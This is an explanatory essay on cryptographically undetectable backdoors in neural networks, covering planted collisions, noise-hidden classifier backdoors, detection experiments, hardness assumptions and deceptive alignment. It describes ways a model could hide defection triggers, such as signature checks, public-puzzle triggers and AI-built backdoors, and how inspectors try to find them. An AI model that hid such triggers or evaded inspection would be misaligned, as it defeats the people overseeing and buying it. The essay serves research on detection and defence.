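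Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that a developer could also use z honestly, as proof of ownership. Nobody could have found z efficiently from the finished model, so a developer who produces it shows that they had a hand in the training. Anyone can check the proof by running the model on z and on a string of zeros and comparing the outputs. Revealing z gives away the backdoor, but the developer could repeat the demonstration with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a secret exists without disclosing it. A seller caught with z could therefore claim to have planted the backdoor only to protect the model from theft.

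Bogdanov and colleagues also tested how well existing methods find collisions in single matrices with 100 inputs and 10, 20 or 30 outputs. For the planted list z, the length of Az was around 10⁻¹⁰. The best results from three search algorithms were between 0.03 and 0.13, hundreds of millions of times larger. A statistical test on the matrix with 30 outputs found no sign that its rows departed from the bell curve.

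These backdoors are much stronger than the theorem allows at such sizes. A matrix generated without a backdoor would almost certainly have no comparable solution, so an inspector with unlimited computing power could recognise the backdoored ones. Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that efficient inspectors can't, but they haven't proved it.

They also trained a small network on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 images of clothing. The network turns each image into a list of numbers, from which a simple classifier can recognise the type of garment with about 89 percent accuracy. The backdoored version gives an ankle boot and a visibly altered copy of it almost the same list, much closer than the lists for two different boots. The backdoor therefore works in a useful network. But the first layer reduces 784 pixels to 256 numbers, for which √(m/n) is about 0.57, so the guarantee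 that nobody can detect the backdoor is weak at this size.

### Claims about trained image classifiers

In most networks in use, training changes all of the initial random weights, and nobody can write down the resulting distribution. Two papers from May 2026 nevertheless try to extend the ReLU result to trained image classifiers.

In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) hide a faint pattern under random noise in the final layers of a trained classifier. They claim to prove that telling the result apart from the same classifier with only the noise added is at least as hard as sparse PCA. Under the usual assumption that sparse PCA is hard, any efficient inspector's advantage over guessing tends to zero as the layers become wider. As with the original ReLU network, that advantage need not be negligible in the cryptographic sense.

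They tested three architectures on three image datasets. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the models assigned between 93.5 and 99.6 percent of images with the trigger to the class the attacker had chosen. On a set of traffic sign images, the rate was only 61 to 75 percent and varied widely between runs.

Three published detection tools were then run on 90 backdoored models and 90 clean models with noise alone. Neural Cleanse, which looks for a class that inputs can be moved into with an unusually small change, flagged 30 of the backdoored models and 31 of the clean ones. FeatureRE flagged 29 backdoored and 28 clean. UNICORN flagged 28 and 15, and was the only tool that did noticeably better than chance overall. Choudhary and colleagues report an average advantage of 0.12, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection. This slightly overstates the tools' performance, because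 it also counts it as an advantage when a tool flags more clean models than backdoored ones.

Simply measuring the classifiers' accuracy might have worked better as a test. Adding noise alone changed accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, but the backdoor reduced it by up to 9. In one type of network, accuracy at recognising house numbers fell from 94.3 to 85.2 percent. An inspector who knows what accuracy to expect could catch such a model without solving sparse PCA. The theorem describes what happens as layers grow without limit, so these results don't refute it, but they show that it doesn't guarantee the backdoor will be hidden in every network of the size tested. The backdoor was much less conspicuous in vision transformers, whose accuracy fell by between 0.2 and 1.4 points.

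Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, object to using models with added noise as the reference for comparison. Honest developers don't add this noise to their finished models, so the reference distribution contains models that ordinary training would not produce. A proof that nobody can tell a backdoored model from those is therefore only weak evidence that it resembles the models honest sellers ship.

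Choudhary and colleagues anticipated the objection. In their view, a detector should judge a model by what it does. The noisy and original versions of a classifier agreed on 97 to nearly 100 percent of images, so a sound detector must accept the noisy version as clean. If it can't distinguish that version from the backdoored one, it must either accept both or wrongly reject a harmless model.

Which side is right depends on the inspector's purpose. A public repository that promises to remove only harmful models can't reject one merely for being noisy, so the argument applies to it. The buyer in our example made no such promise and can refuse both noisy and obfuscated models if honest sellers rarely supply them. But the buyer first has to recognise the noise. This is easy if the original classifier is public, because comparing the weights reveals any change, but it may be difficult if the buyer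 has never seen the original.

Eggen and colleagues use ordinary trained networks as their reference, but they don't prove that their backdoor is undetectable. It strengthens a direction that the network already uses to tell two classes apart. They conjecture that no practical test can distinguish this change from the patterns that training leaves anyway, assuming the inspector can't train clean models for comparison. They acknowledge that the original proof doesn't apply to their backdoor, because it requires a random secret direction and an inspector can partly work out the direction they use.

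The experiments covered 16 pairs of classes, using photographs and three sets of medical images. With the trigger, the backdoored models assigned 85 to 100 percent of images to the wrong class the attacker had chosen. Overall accuracy dropped by as much as 9 points in one case, though usually by less. Neural Cleanse, a well-known detection tool, missed the backdoor in all 16 cases, but this is weak evidence that every efficient inspector would miss it.

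The same triggers often worked on clean models too. In five of the 16 pairs, they fooled the clean model at least 80 percent of the time. In another pair, they never fooled the clean model but fooled the backdoored one 89 percent of the time. Eggen and colleagues conclude that every trained network has such weaknesses and that an attacker only needs to find and amplify them. As with the collisions, finding such a weakness is not evidence of tampering. But here an outsider can exploit the weakness too, so the backdoor contributes less to a trigger's success than the headline figures suggest.

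### From a flipped answer to a policy of defecting

Each of these backdoors only makes a model unusually sensitive, or insensitive, to a particular change in its input. But the seller in our example wants a model that takes the payment, delivers nothing and perhaps reassures the buyer for weeks while the money disappears.

If a classifier makes a single yes-or-no decision, such as whether to release a shipment, flipping its answer is enough to defect. A longer plan, such as taking payment and then withholding delivery, can require flipping some decisions and not others. The cosine backdoor reverses whatever the model would have answered, so the model would refuse to accept payment as well as refuse to deliver.

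The key holder could get around this by flipping only selected decisions, altering the input that leads to the delivery decision and leaving the input about payment alone. But they would have to be present at every step and control what the model reads. The plan to defect stays with the key holder, and the model contains only a hidden way to steer it. A buyer could defend against this by controlling the model's inputs after the deal. That defense would not stop a model that had a complete plan stored in its weights and needed one message to start it.

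Collisions are further from defection, since a model that cooperates on x also cooperates on x + z. A collision causes harm only where the two inputs call for different responses, for instance if a fraud detector should flag an altered record but treats it like the genuine one. The holder can't make just any two records collide, because they have to differ by z or a multiple of it. In the image experiment, the altered boot still looks like a boot covered in static. Adding 1 to some entries of a contract and subtracting 1 from the others is unlikely to produce another contract that anyone would want. Bogdanov and colleagues ask whether a maker could hide other or stronger forms of control.

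A plan to defect also has to be stored somewhere in the model. Kalavasis and colleagues can hide an entire malicious language model, but only with obfuscation. In the constructions with random weights, the later layers come from honest training and contain no such plan. A seller who added a plan would have to put it in those layers, which would then differ from an honest seller's, so the proofs would no longer apply.

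The exception would be an agent that already has a legitimate reason to know how to cheat, like the negotiator mentioned earlier that predicts dishonest opponents. The seller then wouldn't have to add a plan, only a hidden way to make the model act on what it knows. An inspector might find and recognise this knowledge, but honest sellers' negotiators would contain it too.

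## How safe the hardness assumptions are

A seller who hides a backdoor in random weights or behind a signature check relies on a mathematical problem being too hard to solve efficiently. Nobody has proved that any of the problems used for this are that hard. If a buyer finds a fast way to solve one, every backdoor that depends on it loses its protection.

| What the seller hides | Assumption | What an inspector could do if it failed |
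|---|---|---|
| The password of a hash lock, or the signing key of a signature backdoor | One-way functions | Produce triggering messages |
| A clause triggered by an unpredictable passphrase | Learning with errors | Read the condition and the behaviour behind it |
| A secret direction in a cosine network | A continuous version of learning with errors | Detect the backdoor and find its key |
| A secret direction in a ReLU network, or under added noise | Sparse PCA, which is hard if planted clique is | Detect the backdoor |
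| Planted collisions in a deep network | Lattice problems, for the backdoor's strength only | Find collisions without the key, but still not detect the planting |
| A backdoor in an obfuscated network | One-way functions and iO, which Jain, Lin and Sahai build from four further assumptions | Perhaps see through the obfuscation, since no proof would rule it out |

One-way functions are the safest of these assumptions, because each of the others implies that they exist.

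### The problems themselves

Learning with errors (LWE) is the problem of finding secret numbers from approximate equations such as 12s + 45t ≈ 30, where only remainders after division by a fixed number count. School algebra would find s and t if the equations were exact, but with the errors, the task amounts to finding the lattice point nearest to a given point in hundreds of dimensions. A method that solved random LWE puzzles would also solve the hardest cases of certain lattice problems, so a seller who generates a puzzle at random needn't worry about getting an easy one.

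In an example of the planted clique problem, a coin toss decides whether each pair among 10,000 people know each other. The largest group of mutual acquaintances will have about 20 members. If somebody then secretly introduces 30 people to one another, no known efficient algorithm reliably finds them. An inspector could examine every set of about 27 people, but there are around 10⁸⁰ such sets. As the number of people n increases, the number of sets to examine grows much more slowly than 2ⁿ, so making a ReLU network larger adds less protection for the seller than lengthening a password adds for its owner.

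Jain, Lin and Sahai's 2021 construction of iO uses LWE and three other problems:

- Bilinear maps work on numbers hidden in points of an elliptic curve. They let anyone multiply two hidden numbers once, but nobody should be able to recover the numbers.
- Learning parity with noise resembles LWE, except that most equations are exactly right and a few are completely wrong.
- Local pseudorandom generators compute each output bit from a small, fixed number of seed bits.

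Later versions of the construction do not need LWE, according to *Lattice-Based Post-quantum iO from Circular Security with Random Opening Assumption* (Hsieh, Jain and Lin, 2025), but they still need bilinear maps.

### Quantum computers and the broken replacements for iO

A large quantum computer could use Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm to recover the numbers hidden in elliptic curves. The security proofs for iO from well-studied assumptions would then fail. No such computer exists yet, but a buyer can store a model's weights and inspect them again when one does. A quantum computer would weaken simpler locks less. The best general quantum search would cut the work of finding a 128-bit password from about 2¹²⁸ steps to about 2⁶⁴, and a seller can bring it back to about 2¹²⁸ by using 256 bits.

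Cryptographers have therefore tried to build iO from lattices alone. An obfuscated program has to reveal its outputs, so many of these schemes encrypt the program and publish a hint that decrypts only the results. Their security depends on the assumption that the hint reveals nothing else. Jain, Lin and colleagues (2022) broke one version of this assumption, which Devadas and colleagues had proposed, by solving a carefully chosen system of linear equations.

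Hsieh and colleagues list three more assumptions of this type that have failed in some form. For all three, researchers found counterexamples, meaning insecure versions of the scheme that the assumption allows. This work exploited patterns in the hints, or in the errors that the hints exposed, without solving LWE itself.

Hsieh and colleagues propose a new assumption in which the hints, taken alone, look random and expose no errors in any obvious way. *Lattice-based Obfuscation from NTRU and Equivocal LWE* (Cini, Lai and Woo, 2025) also makes the hints as random as possible. Both assumptions are recent, and their predecessors looked plausible too. *Obfuscating Pseudorandom Functions is Post-Quantum Complete* (Branco, Jain and Srinivasan, 2025) instead narrows the problem by showing that, given a strong form of LWE, a method for obfuscating pseudorandom functions would be enough to obfuscate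 all programs. Whether such a method exists is still unknown.

### Lattice problems in 2026

A fast quantum algorithm for LWE would do more damage, because it would also expose the cosine backdoor and the passphrase clause. In August 2026 Daniel Simon, whose work in the 1990s inspired Shor's algorithm, posted a draft in which he claimed to have found one.

The lattice cryptographer Chris Peikert explains the idea on the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever (*AI Lattice Proofs with Chris Peikert*, 2026). Shor's algorithm finds a hidden shift among the rotations of a polygon with an enormous number of sides. Lattice problems translate into a similar puzzle, the dihedral coset problem, in which the polygon can also be flipped over. The flips seem to make the problem hard for quantum computers. Simon claimed to solve it in polynomial time.

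Simon's claim stood for about nine days. Reviewers first found gaps in the proof (Ivezic, 2026, *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems*). Aparna Gupte, Seyoon Ragavan and Mark Zhandry then showed that the algorithm cannot work, because it uses only about the top third of the digits in each number it measures, and those digits contain almost no information about the secret. Apart from a polynomial factor, its advantage over guessing is at most 2^(−n/3), which is about 10⁻³⁰ for n = 300. Simon posted a revised version in October, but Gupte and colleagues have not withdrawn their result.

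Other news from that month made lattice problems look slightly harder. An OpenAI model proved that, in an n-dimensional lattice, it is NP-hard to find a point whose distance from a target is at most n^(1/400) times the minimum. Within days, other people used AI models to raise the factor to almost √n. Peikert called the original proof elegant and unlike anything he had seen.

But cryptography needs the problem to stay hard for factors of about n or more. In 1,000 dimensions, that means factors of about 1,000 and up, whereas n^(1/400) is 1.017 and √n is about 32. The problem is almost certainly not NP-hard for factors beyond √n, because otherwise the polynomial hierarchy would collapse. Peikert therefore takes the result as encouragement, not as proof that lattice cryptography is secure.

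Three papers from the same period, at least some written with AI help, reduced the time for finding the exact shortest vector in an n-dimensional lattice from about 2ⁿ to about 2^(0.7n) steps. This doesn't change security estimates either, because they already assume faster methods that work in practice but haven't been proven to, and because cryptography relies on approximate versions of the problem.

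On 30 November Anthropic published four more papers on lattices. *Anthropic's Claude Found a Theoretical Crack in Post-Quantum Encryption* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an internal version of Claude found a quantum algorithm for module-LWE, a more structured form of LWE that two US encryption standards use. The algorithm beats earlier methods only for keys far larger than anyone uses. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) calls the effect on the underlying mathematics slight. The cosine backdoor and the passphrase clause use LWE without this extra structure.

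### What the Exponential Time Hypothesis was holding up

In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) reported on their blog, *Computational Complexity*. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n yes-or-no variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions that involve three variables each. It held that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c > 0.

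The new algorithm takes roughly exp(n/√log n) steps, according to Aaronson (2026). For a million variables, that is about 10¹¹⁷⁰⁰⁰ steps, compared with about 10³⁰¹⁰⁰⁰ for trying every combination. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. No computer could store an input that large, so the saving is only theoretical.

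The assumptions behind the hidden backdoors survive because they are weaker than the refuted hypothesis. Most of them rule out only polynomial-time algorithms, and the new algorithm's running time, exp(n/√log n), grows faster than any polynomial. The iO construction needs a stronger assumption, that its problems resist every attack of up to 2^(n^ε) steps for some fixed ε > 0. With ε = ½ and n = 1,000,000, that is 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, steps. The new algorithm takes far more steps than that, even for local pseudorandom generators, which translate into this kind of problem most directly.

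Hash locks are even safer. Translating a circuit into 3-SAT adds a variable for nearly every gate, and a standard circuit for SHA-256 has more than 100,000 gates. So by the same formula, the new algorithm would need more than 10¹²⁰⁰⁰ steps to find a 128-bit password, while trying every password takes about 3 × 10³⁸.

Researchers can no longer rely on lower bounds derived from the hypothesis, including some for finding the exact nearest point in a lattice. These problems may still be hard, but there is one fewer argument that they are.

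P versus NP remains open. If P equals NP, all the assumptions in the table fail, because an inspector could efficiently search for the maker's secret. Even then, nobody could reliably detect the planted collisions of Bogdanov and colleagues, though anyone could find other collisions. A proof that P ≠ NP would not be enough for the seller, who also needs hard cases with known answers.

### Weaknesses nobody has published

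The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December are harder to assess, because their joint statement names no algorithm and both companies are withholding their methods. According to the statement, the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so better software won't remove them. The companies say the weaknesses are unrelated to Anthropic's lattice papers. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the technical chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who confirmed that the discovery is new and valid and saw no immediate threat.

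The announcement gives no reason to doubt the lattice-based backdoors, since NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected and some of them use lattices. It leaves more doubt about iO, because the bilinear maps used to build it rely on elliptic curves. The post-quantum standards avoid those curves, and the public can't tell whether the weaknesses extend to bilinear maps.

News reports had claimed that the US National Security Agency asked the companies to pause this research, but the agency disputes this (Barrett, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, 2026). Shafi Goldwasser, who co-wrote the original paper on undetectable backdoors, argued against slowing down, because adversaries could make the same discoveries anyway (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). According to EconoTimes, her position is that the findings don't show that current encryption is failing,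 but they make it more important that organisations can adapt their defences (*Goldwasser Urges Faster Post-Quantum Preparation as AI Advances*, 2026).

A dishonest seller can't easily follow that advice, because a model that the buyer already has will always contain the old method, whereas a bank can replace a weak encryption method on its servers.

### An inspector that is good at cryptanalysis

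The theorems still apply if the buyer's inspector is an AI system that can find such weaknesses itself, because they cover every efficient inspector, however skilled. That skill matters only if an assumption is false, or if the seller has chosen a weak scheme or too small a key.

Sellers could easily make the second kind of mistake. In July 2026, researchers using Claude Mythos Preview found an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers (Anthropic, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, 2026). The theorem about signature backdoors would still hold even if HAWK were completely broken, because it assumes only that some secure signature scheme exists. But a seller who had built a backdoor with HAWK could no longer count on being the only one able to trigger it.

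Bogdanov and colleagues wrote that neural networks had not compromised any standardised cryptographic method and were not expected to. The December announcement makes that expectation look too confident, although their own lattice assumption remains unbroken.

An AI inspector's findings also differ in how easily the buyer can check them. If the inspector produces a message that makes the seller's model steal the payment, the buyer only has to run the model on it, but if it reports a faint statistical pattern in the weights, the buyer has to trust its analysis. Matthew Green makes a similar point about attacks on encryption in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026). He writes that anyone can confirm a complete attack by running it, while confirming a subtle speed-up may take a formal proof and experts to check exactly what it proves.

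Sometimes the second kind of finding leads to the first. Classic McEliece is an encryption scheme whose public keys are supposed to look random. Peikert describes a recent method that distinguishes them from random data in an estimated 2¹¹⁵ steps, far fewer than expected. Attaching an encrypted message to the key and running the same test repeatedly could in principle decrypt the message. None of the backdoors in the table uses this scheme, but a test that detects a hidden structure might similarly help an inspector recover a backdoor key.

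The seller can use AI too, and can test a lock against the best available attacks before delivering the model. Longer passwords and signatures require almost no extra computation. Hiding a direction in random weights more securely requires a larger network, but the buyer may have asked for a smaller one. The buyer can repeat the inspection whenever a better attack appears, although the model may have defected by then.

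The buyer and seller may not have equally capable AI systems. Anthropic and OpenAI are strengthening safeguards that stop their models from helping to develop attacks on widely used cryptography, so a buyer who rents a commercial model may get a weaker inspector than the companies have internally. A seller with access to an unreleased model could know that the buyer's tools can't break a lock. Without that access, the seller can't be sure a lock is safe just because nobody has published a way to break it.

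## Whether ordinary training could produce hidden defection

The backdoors described so far all have a maker who wants the model to defect. An honest seller could also deliver a model that defects, because training sometimes produces behaviour that nobody intended. In 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues described one way this could happen, which they called deceptive alignment. A model might detect that it is in training, behave well to get through it, and act differently once the signs of training are gone. The seller would know no more about the defection than the buyer, and nobody would hold a backdoor key.

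The theorems about planted backdoors don't settle whether an inspector could find this kind of defection.

### Training in the role of the attacker

The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* compares training to an attacker who may plant a backdoor. The honest model corresponds to a model that cooperates everywhere, the backdoored model to a deceptively aligned one, and the trigger to an input that suggests training is over. The analogy is hard to apply because an unrestricted attacker can always defeat the inspector, and a restriction that gives the inspector a chance may not hold for training.

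The comparison does suggest an easier task for the inspector. The undetectable backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues defeat static detection, but a company running a model can also check each input as it arrives (dynamic detection). The buyer's system could do this during the trade and withhold payment if an input seemed to set off a trigger.

### A trigger drawn at random

Christiano and colleagues study dynamic detection as a game about functions that answer 0 or 1:

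1. The attacker, who knows the inspector's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest function f from an agreed class.
2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f on x*, but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. A coin toss decides whether the inspector receives f with a new random input or f* with x*. The inspector can also see the function's answers to further random inputs, and has to say which pair it is.

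An inspector who guesses wins half the time.

The attacker must choose f before seeing the trigger, because otherwise the attacker could win by removing a backdoor from f instead of adding one. In the earlier example of functions that output 1 on exactly one input, an attacker who already knew the trigger could let f output 1 on the trigger and f* output 1 on some other random input. Either way, the inspector would receive a function that outputs 1 on a random input, along with an unrelated random input, and could do no better than guess.

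An attacker who could choose the trigger freely would find it just as easy. They could take any two functions that agree on almost every input, treat either one as the original, and use an input where the two differ as the trigger.

### Learning the function again and taking a vote

If the inspector has unlimited computing power, the result depends on the class's VC dimension, d. This is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class's functions can produce every combination of outputs. Functions that output 1 above some threshold and 0 below it have a VC dimension of 1, because none of them outputs 1 on a small number and 0 on a larger one. For neural networks, the VC dimension is roughly comparable to the number of weights.

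Christiano and colleagues prove that the highest probability of winning that an inspector can guarantee is

max(½, 1 − Θ(dε)),

where Θ(dε) stands for a quantity that stays between two fixed multiples of dε.

The inspector can test a suspicious input by learning the function again. They collect the delivered function's answers to random inputs, train a new function on those examples, and run it on the suspicious input. They repeat this many times with new examples and take the majority answer. If it differs from the delivered function's answer, they report a trigger. The method works because a modest number of random examples will probably not include any input on which the delivered function differs from the honest one, so most of the new functions resemble the honest one.

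Each round uses about m = 1/(5ε) examples. The chance that they include a tampered answer is then at most about one in five, and the learning method they use is wrong on at most a fraction d/m of inputs. After r rounds, the inspector loses with a probability of at most

3d/m + ½e^(−r/200),

which is close to 15dε if r is large. With d = 1,000 and ε equal to one in a million, the inspector needs about 200,000 examples per round and wins at least 98.5 percent of the time after 2,000 rounds.

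If ε is one in a thousand, no method works for every class with this VC dimension. The attacker can take 1,000 equally likely inputs on which the class allows every combination of answers, assign each a random answer, and reverse the answer on the trigger. The result is another random set of answers, so it looks no different from the original.

The Alignment Research Center argues that a learned defection would probably be rare enough for the inspector to win. Suppose the training set has about as many examples as the model has weights, d. A model that defected on much more than one input in d would do so repeatedly during training, and training would remove the behaviour. So the defection rate ε should be small compared with 1/d.

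For a model with a VC dimension of a trillion, keeping the chance of losing near 1 percent would take about 300 trillion examples per round and more than a thousand rounds. The learning method in the proof also takes exponential time. Real training usually needs far fewer examples than these bounds suggest, so a scaled-down version of the vote might still work.

### Why a vote may miss a learned defection

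Nothing connects a random trigger to the rest of the function, so we shouldn't expect newly trained functions to share it. But a deceptively aligned model would work out its own condition for defecting. A new model trained similarly might reason its way to the same conclusion, for instance that an order backed by real money means training is over. If all the new models defect on that order, their vote is unanimous and the inspector accepts it.

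Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that their method may work only because of this flaw in the analogy. They also show that averaging over functions close to the delivered one works almost as well in the game. Both methods replace a strange function with a more normal one, which would help little if deception were a normal result of training. The Alignment Research Center worries that it could be, because planning towards a goal is a general strategy that training may favour.

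### Inspectors with limited computing power

If an efficient algorithm can learn every function in a class, the inspector can detect defection efficiently by using that algorithm for the vote. Christiano and colleagues prove that efficient detection is impossible for the class of polynomial-size circuits if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. No efficient inspector can then do noticeably better than guessing, even when given the trigger.

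In the construction, the honest function f is an obfuscated program that uses a secret key K to give each input a random-looking answer. The backdoored function f* contains a "punctured" version of K, which gives f's answer on every input except the trigger and reveals nothing about f's answer there. For the trigger, f* stores the opposite of f's answer.

Christiano and colleagues show that f and f* look alike by comparing both with a third program, which has the punctured key but stores the correct answer. The third program computes the same function as f, so iO makes those two indistinguishable. It differs from f* only in the stored answer, and nobody without K can tell whether that answer is correct.

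The theorem applies to an honest function whose answers look random, so the model's answer to the trigger doesn't look wrong. But a buyer who sees the model take the payment and refuse to deliver can tell that something is wrong without an inspector. Dynamic detection matters more when the harm is hard to recognise from the output, for example if the model recommends a shipping route that will fail months later.

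Detection can take very little computation for simpler programs. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time until it reaches a leaf, which contains the output. If all inputs are equally likely, the inspector only has to count how many bits the tree checks on the suspicious input.

A leaf reached after k questions covers 2⁻ᵏ of all inputs, so in a tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input has less than a one-in-a-million chance of needing 30 or more questions. Suppose the attacker can change the answer on fewer than 2⁻⁶⁰ of all inputs. If the trigger reaches a leaf after j questions in the honest tree and k in the backdoored tree, the two trees disagree on at least 2^(−j−k) of all inputs, so j + k must be more than 60. A random trigger almost certainly needs fewer than 30 questions in the honest tree, so it needs more than 30 in the backdoored tree.

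Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it examines how the tree reaches its answer. The inspector runs the tree once, without training anything. Christiano and colleagues expect such methods to transfer better to learned defection. When a model classifies an input as coming from outside training, it may be using a part of its network that is inactive on almost all other inputs, and an inspector could look for that unusual activity.

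A circuit can check for a rare condition without taking any unusual step. Thomas Read found a pair of logical formulas that disagree on only one input. In the backdoored formula, every gate receives each possible pattern of bits at least an eighth of the time on random inputs. An inspector who checks the gates one by one will see nothing odd on the trigger, even if the formula has 100 input bits and the trigger is therefore one of 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs. Rewriting the formula would expose the condition, but Christiano and colleagues don't have a general method for doing this. They leave open whether efficient detection is possible for all shallow circuits.

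### Whether training would find a lock

Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything as exact as a punctured key inside an obfuscated program. Training makes small changes to the weights that improve the model's results. A password check that never passes during training doesn't improve them, and neither does half of one, so training can't build the check gradually unless its parts are useful for something else.

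*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a related result about attackers who can influence a model only through the labels of its training examples. These labels mark which inputs are triggers, so the model has to learn the trigger rule from examples. An inspector with as many labelled examples can repeat the training and obtain a model that recognises triggers about as well. If no efficient algorithm can learn the rule, training can't install it either.

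Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using trigger rules that depended on a secret key. When the key was a single position in the input, the attacker's and inspector's success rates rose together. When the key was random and could be recovered only by solving a problem related to learning with errors, both rates stayed at chance.

The inspector in this theorem needs labelled examples of triggers, which a buyer usually won't have before the deal. The theorem is also about recovering the trigger rule, which can be harder than noticing that a backdoor exists. And it covers only rules that can be learned from labelled examples. Nobody labels examples of when a deceptively aligned model should defect, so any defection would have to be a by-product of other things the model learned.

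Such a by-product could be hard to find even if no cryptography hid it, though better tools might reveal it. Researchers still can't explain most of what trained networks compute, and the Alignment Research Center considers it much more plausible that training could hide a condition in this informal sense. To infer from several clues that nobody is watching, a model could use abilities that training rewards anyway, such as telling a genuine order from a practice one.

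### A key the model cannot hold

If a model's weights are public, an inspector who understands them can copy any password stored in plain form, or any key that both creates and checks secret codes. Kaneko points out that supplying the key with the input doesn't hide it either if the inspector sees everything the model receives.

The model can still recognise a trigger that it cannot produce. It might store the hash of a password or the verification key of a signature scheme, as in the backdoors described earlier. But someone else would have to hold the password or the signing key, and ordinary training does not give either to anyone.

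A model could use a public puzzle as its trigger for defection. In Christiano's example, a model defects when it is shown the factors of RSA-2048, a large number that nobody is known to have factored. A model that learned about this number from its training data might choose this trigger on its own, because testers could not produce the factors. An inspector who understood the weights would still discover the plan.

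Two copies of a public model also have trouble sharing a secret greeting, because an inspector who runs the model under the same conditions can obtain any greeting that a copy can work out from its weights. The copies would need a secret from elsewhere, such as private notes that the inspector never sees. Obfuscated weights might also protect a key, but some process would have to obfuscate them first.

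### An AI system as the maker

An AI system that builds or edits another model could hide defection in it deliberately, without relying on training to produce a hidden trigger by accident. The security proofs for backdoors don't depend on whether the maker is human. An AI with control over the new model's weights could generate a pair of signature keys and insert a signature check, or it could plant the collisions described by Bogdanov and colleagues by choosing the first layer's random numbers.

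If it can only label training examples, Kaneko's result limits it to installing trigger rules that are efficiently learnable. That limit no longer applies if it can also tailor the training inputs to a secret key, choose the random numbers used in training, or edit the weights.

The AI also has to keep the backdoor key somewhere outside the new model. An inspector may find the key by searching the AI's notes, files and messages, even if the new model's weights reveal nothing.

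Showing that an AI is well-behaved would not show that the AIs it designs are too. David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, gives the example of an AI that guards a vault and is free to design another AI for the job. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), he warns against explaining the second AI's good results by saying that it is competent and pursues the goal it was given, since it could produce the same results by tampering with the cameras. An ARC researcher agreed in a 2026 reply and added that even an aligned AI might fail to align the systems it builds.

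### What the training record adds

An inspector who knows how a model was made may be able to detect defection that is hidden in its finished weights, just as someone who watches a person multiply two large primes doesn't have to factor the product. In the punctured-key construction, for example, an inspector with the original key K could compute the honest answer to the trigger and see that the backdoored function gives a different one.

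Ordinary training doesn't produce a key like K, but developers can keep a record of the data, the random numbers and the network's intermediate versions. The Alignment Research Center has suggested studying a version of the game in which the inspector can see the attacker's computation, as an analogy for observing training.

This idea is now central to ARC's plan for estimating how often a model would behave catastrophically. If someone obfuscated a model's weights with iO, analysing them afterward would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC therefore wants to identify new structure as training adds it and pass it to the program that makes the estimate. If the model learned a fact of chemistry that humans didn't know, the program would also receive that fact and could use it to evaluate the model's plans.

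But someone with a complete record of training may not be able to interpret it. A single training step may change billions of weights slightly, and the change that matters for defection may be spread across all of them. ARC says it doesn't yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of turning structure into useful advice for its estimates.

The record also has to cover how the seller chose the random numbers before training began. Repeating the training run doesn't expose the cosine backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues, because the seller hides the secret in those numbers. A dishonest seller could also supply a false account of how they chose them.

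### Whether there is always an explanation to find

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) bases its approach on the assumption that a surprising property of a network always has an explanation in the network's structure. The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed a similar principle, that anything in mathematics that looks like an outrageous coincidence has a reason behind it. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) turns this idea into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, which never give two different inputs the same output.

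The circuits have 3n input bits and 3n output bits. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. If a circuit with n = 10 behaved like a random permutation, each of the roughly one million inputs ending in ten zeros would have a 1/1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros. We would expect about 1,024 such cases, and the probability of finding none would be about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵.

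According to the conjecture, there is an efficient verifier that takes a circuit and a short explanation, then accepts or rejects the circuit. For every circuit with the surprising property, some explanation makes the verifier accept. For 99 percent of random circuits, no explanation does. If the figure were 100 percent, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt because it would mean that every puzzle without a solution has a short proof that there is none. The 99 percent version allows the verifier to wrongly accept some circuits.

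The conjecture is compatible with iO because it doesn't imply that anyone can find the explanation efficiently. For an obfuscated circuit, the explanation could include the original circuit and the obfuscator's random choices. The verifier could repeat the obfuscation, confirm that it produces the same circuit, and examine the original. Whoever obfuscated the circuit would have this information, but an inspector with only the finished circuit might never find it. This is another reason to look for explanations during training.

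*Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) proposes a version of the conjecture for neural networks. It identifies random networks whose outputs for different inputs are almost independent, so a surprising pattern in the outputs calls for an explanation. The units in these networks must have an average output of zero on normally distributed inputs, which ReLUs do if we subtract about 0.4 from their output. Dunbar and Aaronson think a proof of the conjecture with an accurate verifier would be evidence that rare behaviour leaves detectable structure. If the conjecture is false, circuits that nobody can explain may be common, and we should expect to find them in AI models.

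Nobody has proved the conjecture. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) shows that, under an additional assumption, it implies much stronger versions of itself. The conjecture is therefore more useful if true, but sceptics also have more ways to refute it.

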